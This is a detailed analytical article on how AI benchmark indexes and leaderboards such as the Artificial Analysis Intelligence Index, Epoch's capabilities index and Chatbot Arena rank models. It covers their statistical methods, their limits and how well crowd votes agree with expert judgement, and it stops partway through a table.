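| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weight | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 15% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 10% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 28% at most | 15% | at least 2.7 |
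| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 61% | 45% | 10% | 1.6 |

These add up to about 11 points. The other five tests make up half the index but contribute very little to the gap, and on one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi beat every other model. All four tests in the table were new or revised in version 5. HLE-Diamond and CritPt have the same weight, but HLE-Diamond contributes twice as much because the models' scores on it are further apart. A test's influence on the ranking therefore depends on the spread of its scores as well as its published weight.

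New models came out between the two versions, which could explain some of the change. But the gap also grew between two models that both versions ranked, from at most 11 points to 25. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 fell from at least 42 to 32.

One possible explanation is that open-weight developers had tuned their models to public tests. Epoch AI reports some evidence that they do this more aggressively than other companies, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. The move to private tests may have exposed some of this effect. But tuning can't fully explain the change, because Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond are both public and account for more than half of the 12 points. A simpler explanation is that the older tests were too easy to separate the models, in which case the real gap may have been there all along. Either way, "3 points behind"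 described results on one panel and could not safely be treated as a general measure of how far behind open-weight models were.

For the same reason, scores from different versions aren't comparable. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released in August, and 51 on version 4.3 in September. Artificial Analysis called it the best model available in its August announcement, and nothing suggests the model had become worse by September.

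This makes the index awkward for following progress over several years. Globaia, a website that used it for a chart going back to 2023, switched to Epoch AI's index in November because Artificial Analysis had re-scored only the newest models for version 5. Artificial Analysis now offers a second scale for this purpose, the Progress Index. Its *AI Trends* describes the scale as an estimate from item response theory, the branch of statistics that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Epoch AI's index uses a closely related method.

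### Estimating capability and difficulty together

The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows this formula:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. The formula has the same form as the one behind Arena's ratings, with a benchmark in place of the opposing model. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes with capability around that point. A model half a unit above a benchmark's difficulty should score 62% if the slope is 1 and 82% if the slope is 3.

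A model with a capability of 2.2 has an expected score of 1/(1 + e^−2.2), or about 90%, on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On a hard benchmark with a difficulty of 3.6 and the same slope, capability minus difficulty is −1.4, so the expected score is about 20%.

The curve also shows why a saturated benchmark barely separates strong models. On the easy benchmark, models with capabilities of 5 and 6 would score 99.3% and 99.8%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. On a benchmark with difficulty 5.5, the same two models would score 38% and 62%.

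In practice nobody knows the capabilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer has to work backwards from the scores. The fit depends on models that have taken more than one benchmark. In this example, model B has taken both tests, A only the easy one and C only the hard one. The figures in brackets are predictions:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | (7%) | 1.0 |
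| B | 90% | 20% | 2.2 |
| C | (97%) | 50% | 3.6 |

If we set the easy test's difficulty at 0 and both slopes at 1, A's score of 73% gives it a capability of 1.0, and B's 90% gives it 2.2. B's 20% on the hard test means the test lies 1.4 units above B, at 3.6. Since C scored 50% on that test, C's capability is also 3.6. C is therefore 2.6 units ahead of A, although they have no test in common.

The comparison depends on the accuracy of the scores of B, the linking model. Suppose B had seen some of the hard test's questions during training and scored 40% instead of 20%. The hard test's estimated difficulty would then drop to 2.6, and C's estimated capability would fall by one unit even though C's own score was accurate. Including many models that took more than one of the benchmarks reduces the effect of such errors. These models are also needed to estimate the slopes, since one model's score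 can't determine both a benchmark's difficulty and its slope.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so more than four-fifths were missing. They left out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks, a minimum Epoch AI still uses. The computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty that discourages extreme values.

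Before the fit, Epoch AI corrects for lucky guesses. A model that picks at random on a four-option test will score 25% on average, so Epoch AI rescales the results so that 25% counts as zero. A raw score of 70% becomes 60%, because the model has covered 45 of the 75 points between 25% and a perfect score.

### Setting the zero and the unit

As with Arena's ratings, the data determine only differences, so the zero is arbitrary. Here the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes doesn't change the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. Using other benchmarks as the anchor changed the results only slightly.

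For the public index, Epoch AI converts capabilities to a more convenient scale, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the 2025 paper, the June 2024 version of Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65, so the 0.84-unit difference would become 20 points. The original GPT-4, at 1.60, would then be at 125. Current values differ somewhat because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive. A model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130, and even the distances between models depend on the assumption that the same curve fits every benchmark.

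Ho and colleagues also tried replacing that assumption with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well. Treating capability as a single number is a bigger simplification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding test than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. A specialist model can therefore get a low overall score despite being excellent in its own field. Factor analysis, a method for finding how many separate abilities a set of scores reflects, can help test whether one number is still a fair summary.

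### Hidden weights

Epoch AI's choice of which benchmarks to collect works partly like a set of weights, even though Epoch AI does not decide by hand that one benchmark is harder or more informative than another. If the collection has five mathematics tests and one writing test, mathematics will have more influence on the fit. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight, although the questions would be the same. They think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

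The source of the scores also matters, because developers reported many of the older results themselves and may have published only the flattering ones. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards. Ho and colleagues also looked for signs of tuning. They estimated capabilities from recent benchmarks on which a major developer had publicly reported results, and compared them with estimates from recent benchmarks on which none had. The first set of estimates was 0.12 units higher on average, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. This result doesn't rule out tuning by particular companies. In the same data, only 0.14 units separated GPT-5 from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, so even a modest advantage for one company could change where its models rank.

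### Where experts enter

People with training in a field contribute a great deal to both panels, mostly before any model takes a test. Artificial Analysis gives the most detail:

| Step | Intelligence Index | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks and questions | industry experts, software maintainers, scientists | makers of each benchmark, often experts |
| Setting answer keys and scoring guides | largely experts | makers of each benchmark |
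| Choosing the tests | the company's staff | Epoch AI's staff |
| Setting the weights | the company's staff | the statistical fit, given the chosen tests |
| Grading the answers | programs and model judges | varies by benchmark |
| Putting the models in order | weighted average | statistical fit |

Industry experts worked on AA-Briefcase, physicists helped correct errors and unclear wording in CritPt, and experts reviewed each task in Terminal-Bench-Science. Maintainers of open-source projects helped build FrontierCode, which tests whether they would accept a model's change to their software. For GDP.pdf, experts wrote 1,275 criteria that answers have to meet.

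Model judges help grade tests that make up 60% of the Intelligence Index, though on some of these they only compare an answer with a key. Programs alone grade the other 40%. Experts make their judgements in advance, instead of reading the models' answers and saying which is better, and this keeps the grading consistent and cheap. But a scoring guide covers only what its writers thought of. An expert reading an answer about an insurance contract might notice a dangerous error that no criterion mentions. The judge for GDP.pdf is less likely to, because it is given one criterion at a time and doesn't have the original document.

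The main Epoch index uses no crowd votes. Its formula needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out tests that produce chess-style ratings, including the crowd-voted WebDev Arena. If the index agrees with a public vote, it is not because both counted the same votes.

### What the operators have checked

Artificial Analysis says it is confident that its index is more useful for comparing language models than any other metric, but it does not report comparing the index with an expert ranking of models. It does report a check of its grading against human judgement. To choose the model that decides whether an answer matches the key, it compared candidates with human judgement on Humanity's Last Exam and AA-LCR. This supports the claim that the index marks such answers correctly, but it does not show whether the nine tests, with these weights, rank models as experienced professionals would.

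Ho and colleagues write that their results appear consistent with expert assessments, but they did not use a formal expert ranking either. They compared the order with their own experience and that of other users, noting for example that GPT-5 came out above o3. Almost any sensible panel would rank those two that way, since GPT-5 was the newer model from the same company. Google DeepMind, whose models appear on the scale, funded the project and employed two of the five authors.

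Their stronger check used time horizons estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Six single benchmarks did better than the combined measure, but each of those six had results for no more than 13 of the models.

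The comparison shows that the combined score can predict results on tasks outside the original panel. However, METR's tasks were mostly about software, and they were another set of tests rather than judgements by people who had used the models' work. The same check would be less independent today because Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons in the index.

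## Do benchmark panels measure one ability, and do they match outside rankings?

Combining many tests into one score makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. They generally do. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs, using models tested on both, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Its capabilities index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, but a high figure is expected because the index is calculated from those same benchmarks. The lowest correlation with the index was 0.46, so at least one benchmark ranks models rather differently from the index.

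The effect of a test's subject is less clear. Epoch AI's summary gives a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Its methods note swaps the two figures and counts 15 benchmarks instead of 17. If the summary is right, models specialise a little.

Some of the agreement may reflect the models' ages. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and nearly any test would put those two in the same order. Suppose two tests each rank five new models above five old ones, but their orders within each group of five are unrelated. The squared rank differences will add up to 40 on average, which gives ρ = 1 − 240/990, or about 0.76. That is slightly above Epoch AI's median, although neither test would help predict which of the five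 new models does best on the other.

### One factor or several?

Twelve tests make 66 pairs, too many correlations to take in at a glance. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why the scores rise and fall together. The idea goes back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, argued that people's results on different mental tests reflect one general factor. With a single factor, the model for test $j$ is

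$$x_j = \lambda_j F + e_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the model's standardised score on test $j$, in standard deviations above or below the average, and $F$ is the model's level on the hidden factor. The loading $\lambda_j$ measures how closely the test follows the factor, and $e_j$ covers what is specific to that test. If the tests share only this factor, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. Two coding tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should therefore correlate at 0.72. If they actually correlate at 0.9, they share something that the general factor doesn't cover, and the analyst may add a second factor for it.

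Researchers disagree about when to stop adding factors. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites one study that found three factors in 27 tasks and another that found eight in 44 benchmarks. Zhu observes that the number of factors depends as much on the stopping rule as on the data.

Zhu's own data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on July 6, 2026. They included 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, where a configuration is one model at one effort setting. Four of the benchmarks (GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ³-Banking and τ²-Bench) were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. Zhu's main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

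The 12 tests agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Zhu decided how many factors to keep using parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is stronger than one that random data of the same size might produce. The factor strengths add up to 12, one for each test. The first factor had a strength of 9.53, far above the random-data threshold of 1.79. The second had a strength of 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so this method supports keeping only one factor.

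Zhu also reports that the first factor carried 74.5% of the common variance, the variation that the tests share. A single factor would carry 100% by definition, so Zhu extracted three to calculate this share, although no stopping rule supported three. Used alone to predict scores on the economic tests, the first of these factors explained only 11% of the variation, while a plain average of the other tests explained 77%. The 74.5% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of performance due to general ability. The average's success is better evidence that one number captures most of the differences between models.

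### Newer and larger models

If children aged 6 to 16 took tests in spelling, arithmetic and geography, their scores would correlate strongly, mainly because older children do better at all three. To find out whether spelling and arithmetic are separate abilities, you would have to compare children of the same age.

Zhu made a similar adjustment for models' release dates, which accounted for about half the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu predicted each score from the release date and analysed only what was left over. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points was just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance, and its 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are consistent with no drop. When Zhu used one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. The effect of release date on the factor structure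 is uncertain.

Kearns studied the same problem using model size, measured by the number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models with published sizes. According to Zhu's summary, a single factor explained 72% of the common variance and correlated with size. Removing the part of each score that size predicted reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. The tests still had a good deal in common, but some of their agreement had come from including both small and large models in the sample.

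Larger models may do better precisely because they are more capable, so subtracting the effect of size may also remove real differences in capability. Kearns therefore proposes a "structured capabilities model" in which size helps predict a model's capabilities, and those capabilities predict its benchmark scores with some measurement error. An ordinary factor analysis leaves out the link between size and capabilities, so its general factor can end up as a proxy for size. The competing approach, observational scaling laws, leaves out measurement error, so the capabilities it estimates can reflect quirks of particular benchmarks. Kearns reports that the structured model fits the data better than factor analysis, allowing for its complexity, and predicts scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than scaling laws do.

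Neither study shows that the general factor isn't real. Zhu says that the date adjustment removes some real progress, since later models have better data and training methods. Someone asking how far AI has advanced since 2023 wants to measure that progress. But a company choosing between two models released in the same month needs to know about the differences that remain after the trend is removed, and high correlations among a panel's benchmarks are weaker evidence about those differences.

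### Do tests of paid work measure something separate?

There is little reason to give the economic tests their own column on a leaderboard if their results only repeat those of the academic tests. Zhu checked for this overlap in two ways, with hypotheses and thresholds fixed in advance.

In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the four economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own after accounting for release dates. They didn't, because parallel analysis again kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks grouped together, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But the factors were strongly correlated and the loadings were imprecise, so Zhu treats the grouping as a hypothesis for later work.

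The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 gave a typical error of 0.474 standard deviations. Using three factors instead cut the error to 0.433 and raised the explained variation from 77% to 81%. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks, but for τ²-Bench the interval included zero. These results come from linear methods. Methods based on decision trees did better with the average than with the three factors, but they predicted less accurately overall.

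The two tests gave opposite results because they had very different standards. The structural test required the economic benchmarks to share enough extra variation to be distinguishable from random noise with only 96 configurations, while the predictive test required only that the three factors improve predictions slightly but consistently. Both results can be true if one number captures most of the differences between models but omits some useful detail.

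Passing the predictive test doesn't show that professional work is a separate ability. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the four economic ones. And when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, he still used the other three to predict it. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would be a sharper test, but didn't run it.

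Version 5 of the Intelligence Index includes none of the four economic benchmarks in the form Zhu studied, so these figures may not hold for the current panel.

### Why internal agreement isn't enough

Kearns notes that several imperfect mathematics tests should together give a better estimate than any one of them, because of the law of large numbers. If one answer key is too strict and another too lenient, their errors partly cancel out, but errors that all the tests share remain.

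Suppose 12 tests measure 12 unrelated skills, but half the variance in each score comes from how familiar a model is with public exam questions. Any two tests will then correlate at 0.5. If each score has a variance of 1, averaging all 12 reduces the variance from the skills to about 0.04 (0.5/12) but leaves the variance from familiarity at 0.5, so familiarity would account for about 92% of the variance in the panel's score. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, and no one could tell from the scores alone that it was familiarity and not ability.

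Real panels have several possible sources of shared error, including public questions and the common scoring formats that Desai and colleagues studied. In Zhu's data, one company ran every model with the same software. This makes the scores comparable, but if the software suits some models better than others, it could favour those models on all 12 tests.

Zhu accepts that both tests use only leaderboard data and so can't show whether a high score predicts good professional work. Testing that would require an independent assessment of the work.

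### Benchmarks fitted to Arena

Arena is the most convenient outside criterion, because it covers hundreds of models and its votes don't depend on an answer key. Some researchers have therefore designed benchmarks to reproduce its ranking. Arena-Hard, which members of the Chatbot Arena team released in 2024, uses difficult prompts from the site's visitors, and a model judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Its makers assessed it partly by how closely its ranking matched Arena's. *Chatbot Arena Estimate*, an industry paper from the 2025 NAACL conference, combines scores from existing benchmarks and cites the combined scores' correlation with Arena's ratings as evidence that the method works.

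Such benchmarks let developers estimate roughly how a new version will do on Arena without waiting for thousands of votes. But when a team chooses questions or weights to reproduce Arena's order, the match is not independent evidence for either ranking. Checking the benchmark on models released later would show that it still predicts Arena, but not that Arena measures capability.

A benchmark fitted to Arena's ranking is likely to reproduce any distortion in it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies tested models privately on Arena and published only selected scores. It also reports that makers of proprietary models could tune their models to Arena because they had much better access to its data than makers of open models did.

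Selective publication can inflate ratings even if nobody tunes anything. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, each with a margin of error of 10 points, and publishes only the highest rating. Luck alone will make that rating about 8 points too high on average, more than the gap between first and second place on Arena in late November. A benchmark that reproduced the inflated order would appear to confirm it.

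Agreement between Arena and a panel that doesn't use its votes would mean more. However, *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract pattern puzzles, didn't necessarily have higher Arena ratings. This is fairly weak evidence about panels, because ARC-AGI tests one narrow kind of problem and the paper shows the comparison in a chart without a correlation coefficient.

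Their definition of generality is more helpful here. Dhar and colleagues define it as a model's average performance over a range of tasks:

$$E(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

In this formula, $f_M(t)$ is how well model $M$ performs on task $t$, and $Q$ is the mix of tasks. Changing the mix can reverse the order of two models, just as changing a panel's weights can. Artificial Analysis chooses its mix, while Arena's depends on what visitors type, so the two rankings could differ even if both measured performance perfectly.

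### The Intelligence Index against Arena

Arena and Artificial Analysis often test the same model at different effort settings, so few current models can be compared cleanly. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort are three leading models with matching settings in both rankings. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a less certain fourth, because Arena lists it at maximum effort but Artificial Analysis names no setting.

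The index order for the two newest models comes from Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, which uses version 5.0.1 and ranks Fable 5.2 first and Carbon in the top four. At the launch of version 5 in October, Argon scored 50 and Kimi 46. The table keeps them in that order, on the assumption that the later correction to one test didn't reverse it. The ratings are Arena's from November 22, except for Kimi's, which is from mid-November.

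| Model | Place on the index | Arena rating | Place on Arena | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1 | 1,502 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 2 | 1,527 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 3 | 1,520 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 | 1,485 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The places are rankings among these four models only. The squared differences in place add up to 6, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. That is some agreement, but a random ordering of the four models would have a 9 in 24 chance of agreeing at least as well.

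The result also depends heavily on Fable 5.2. Without it, the other three models are in the same order on both lists. Arena's votes don't show whether Carbon or Argon is better, so more battles could plausibly swap their ranks, which would lower ρ to 0.2.

With Claude Opus 5.5 added, the rankings of the five models agree only weakly, and the exact ρ depends on the effort setting. Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5.5 a score of 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, but Arena tests it at high effort. If we use the score of 58, ρ is 0.3. If its score at high effort falls between Kimi's and Argon's, ρ rises to 0.4, and if it falls below Kimi's, ρ drops to 0.2.

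The two rankings differ most on OpenAI's models, which are not in the table. When version 5 of the index launched, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55, both ahead of every Google model on it. In mid-November, the highest-placed OpenAI model on Arena was 23rd, with a rating of 1,485. That was 37 points behind Argon, so the OpenAI model would be expected to win about 45 of 100 battles between the two.

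Small gaps on Arena also make some disagreements look larger than they are. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 on version 4.3 of the index, Claude Fable 5 scored 50 and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48, according to the newsletter The Code. Their Arena ratings in November were 1,502, 1,504 and 1,498, respectively. The two Claude models swap places, which gives ρ = 0.5, but the votes don't reliably separate any two of the three models, so the swap may be due to chance.

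The gap between Carbon and Fable 5.2 is harder to attribute to chance. The model that ranks lower on the index leads by 25 points on Arena, about twice the margin of error on the difference. This is probably because the two rankings involve different work. Arena heads its text leaderboard with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" The index mostly covers long professional, coding and scientific tasks, and Artificial Analysis says the index may not apply directly to every use.

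The costs show roughly how different the tasks are. The median Arena task with Opus 5.5 at high effort costs about $0.08, while an average task on the index costs $0.98 even at low effort and $10.04 at maximum effort. A model could be excellent at long projects without giving Arena visitors a noticeably better answer to a short question. Carbon is expected to win only about 54% of its battles against Fable 5.2, so its Arena lead gives a company that wants a model for long projects little reason to choose it.

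### Experts as the outside criterion

A low correlation between the index and Arena doesn't show which is closer to expert judgement. To find out, researchers would need to have experts rank the same models and then compare both lists with the experts' ranking. The studies above used other criteria.

Zhu also describes a study by Wan and colleagues that comes closer to professional work. They built benchmarks for particular occupations and checked, across ten models, whether these predicted GDPval scores better than general benchmarks did. In most comparisons, the occupational benchmarks predicted the scores as well or better. That suggests a buyer should look for tests that resemble the job. But GDPval is itself a benchmark, and the study didn't compare a panel and Arena with an expert ranking of whole models.

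Even without such a ranking, the correlation between a panel and Arena limits how closely both can match the experts. If each had a rank correlation of 0.9 with the same expert ranking, their correlation with each other would have to be at least 0.62 (2 × 0.9² − 1). If their correlation with each other is only 0.4, they can't both correlate with the expert ranking at more than about 0.84. But a panel and Arena could each correlate at 0.7 with expert judgement and have no correlation with each other.

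An expert ranking of the four models in the table might not show whether the index or Arena is the better guide. Suppose experts put Carbon first, then Fable 5.2, Argon and Kimi. Their order would differ from the index by one swap at the top and from Arena by one swap in the middle, so both would have ρ = 0.8 with the experts. If the experts instead put Fable 5.2 first, then Carbon, Argon and Kimi, the index would match their order exactly and Arena would have ρ = 0.4.

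To rank models overall, the organisers would also have to decide how much weight to give the verdicts from each field, as Artificial Analysis does for its tests.

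## How often do crowd voters and experts prefer the same answer?

Several teams have shown experts and members of the public the same answers and counted how often the two groups preferred the same one. When the public's votes came from Chatbot Arena, the groups agreed in 72 to 83% of comparisons, while pairs of experts agreed in 77 to 90%. The difference is small, but those studies used few comparisons, and their experts were graduate students. In studies of factual errors, emotional support and literary writing, the public and the experts often agreed much less.

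### The check behind Chatbot Arena

The best-known figures come from the site's founders. Chiang and colleagues sampled 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama 2 13B, a small open model, or GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They gave two experts the prompts and anonymous answers and asked them to check facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per battle. They then compared the experts' choices with the visitors' original votes.

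The crowd agreed with an expert on 72.8% to 83.1% of battles, depending on the expert and the models. The two experts agreed with each other on 89.8% of the battles against Llama and 79.4% of those against GPT-3.5. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the crowd's votes agreed well with the experts' and counted this among the reasons to trust the leaderboard.

But GPT-4 Turbo won most of these battles whoever judged them, so a good deal of agreement was inevitable. Against Llama, the crowd preferred it 81.2% of the time and the first expert 89.4%. If their choices had been otherwise unrelated, they would still have agreed on about 75% of battles (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). They actually agreed on 72.8%. The same calculation for the other pairs of raters, treating every vote as a win or a loss, gives these results:

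| GPT-4 Turbo against | Raters | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 13B | expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
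| GPT-3.5 Turbo | expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

The kappas are rough, because even with 160 battles for each pair of models, every agreement rate would have a margin of error of 5 to 7 points. They show that most of the headline agreement came from GPT-4 Turbo's large lead. The crowd wasn't necessarily worse than the experts, who agreed with each other no better than with the crowd on the GPT-3.5 battles. The study contains little evidence on whether a crowd voter and an expert would notice the same strengths and faults in two answers of similar quality.

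The check does support the more modest claim that the crowd and the experts both put GPT-4 Turbo well ahead of two much weaker models. On Arena's scale, the crowd's win rates correspond to leads of about 250 points over Llama and 200 over GPT-3.5, and the experts' to leads of 270 to 370. By comparison, Arena's top ten in late November 2026 spanned only 26 points. The order of the two weaker models is uncertain, because GPT-4 Turbo beat Llama more often than it beat GPT-3.5 according to the crowd and the first expert, but slightly less often according to the second.

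The choice of experts also limits the claim. They were graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, where Arena began. The site's prompts covered about 600 topics, including poetry, programming and medicine, and Chiang and colleagues don't mention giving students prompts from their own subjects. It is therefore safer to treat them as careful general readers who looked things up. Their agreement with a crowd vote is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that a doctor would agree with the crowd about a medical answer.

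Chiang and colleagues attribute the disagreement between crowd voters and experts mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Some of it could just as well come from student experts who misread what a voter wanted.

### How closely do experts agree with each other?

MT-Bench provides a larger sample of expert votes. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities. They cast about 3,000 votes on answers to MT-Bench's two-part questions, which cover subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding.

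When two labellers both picked a winner, they picked the same one 81% of the time on the first part of a question and 82% on the second. When ties counted as a third option, agreement fell to 63% and 67%. This is partly because chance agreement is lower with three options, but agreement on the first part also fell after correcting for chance, from 0.62 to about 0.45 (using Brennan and Prediger's kappa). Leaving out ties removed about a third of the comparisons, those in which at least one person saw no clear winner, so the rates without ties describe the easier comparisons.

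Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a judge. When a labeller's choice differed from GPT-4's, they showed the labeller GPT-4's argument. The labellers called the argument reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Competent readers would evidently disagree about the verdict in many battles, so it would be unfair to expect a crowd to match experts every time.

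MT-Bench can't show whether Arena's crowd reaches the experts' level, because Zheng and colleagues analysed crowd votes on different answers from those the experts judged. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) later made the direct comparison, using battles about images. For each pair of models, four PhD students judged five English battles from Chatbot Arena, producing 516 expert labels in total. On 100 battles that three of the students had judged, the crowd agreed with a student 72% of the time and the students agreed with each other 77% of the time, excluding ties. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%. A crowd vote therefore predicted a student's judgement almost as well as another student's vote did, and with only 100 battles, the gap could be due to chance.

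Chou and colleagues also fitted ratings to the experts' labels, and the resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the crowd's. This is better evidence for Arena than its founders' check, because it covers a whole ranking instead of two lopsided pairs. However, the 17 models ranged from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro down to weak open models, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. The expert ranking was also imprecise. With about 60 labels per model, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points, and this noise may have lowered the correlation. The study supports the crowd's broad ordering of strong and weak models, but it had too few labels to check the order of close rivals.

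### Errors that the public misses

In an ordinary battle, nobody knows for certain which answer is better. Wu and Aji (2023) avoided this problem in *Style Over Substance* by adding faults to the answers deliberately. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the number and seriousness of factual errors, and the quality of the English. They then treated each way of answering as a separate model and rated all 12 on a chess-style scale.

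The public in this study were 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Unlike Arena's crowd voters, they judged answers to questions they hadn't asked. The 20 experts each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Wu and Aji left out questions that needed specialist knowledge, so they were mainly testing differences in education and care.

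Some of the errors were absurd. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Even so, the crowd workers gave long answers with several major errors a higher rating than short, correct ones:

| Type of answer | Crowd workers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
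| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

The experts penalised serious mistakes heavily, putting the short, correct answers 137 points above the long ones with major errors, while the crowd workers put the short answers 55 points below. But length also influenced the experts, who preferred a long answer with one minor error to a short one with none.

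The crowd workers seem to have mostly missed the errors or not checked for them, rather than noticing them and deciding that extra detail mattered more. Wu and Aji tested this by asking for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, the crowd workers rated short, correct answers at 963 and short answers with major errors at 955, while the experts rated them at 1040 and 787.

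On single comparisons, the crowd workers and experts agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.08. There is no comparable figure for agreement between experts, because only one expert judged each of the 200 comparisons in the expert sample. The two groups' overall rankings of the 12 types of answer were much closer, with a rank correlation of 0.83, calculated from the published ratings. Averaging over many votes removed much of the noise, and both groups ranked the long, correct answers first. Despite the high correlation, they disagreed seriously about the long answers full of major errors, which the crowd workers ranked fifth and the experts ranked ninth.

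### Emotional support, empathy and fiction

More recent studies have chosen experts trained in the subject itself. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts in which people described their troubles. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The study tested whether people could recognise three behaviours: soothing the writer, offering a new way to see the situation, and endorsing the writer's own account of what happened or who was to blame. Endorsement can entrench a mistaken or harmful view, though it isn't always wrong.

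Two raters from a university's professional counselling programme judged 60 of the replies. A group of 94 American adults judged those 60 and 30 more, with about three people rating each reply. The kappas here are weighted, which means that near misses on the rating scale count as partial agreement:

| Behaviour | Kappa between the two experts | Kappa between lay average and expert average | Share of cases confirmed by both experts that a lay majority detected |
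|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.53 | 86% |
| Offering a new view | 0.69 | 0.51 | 67% |
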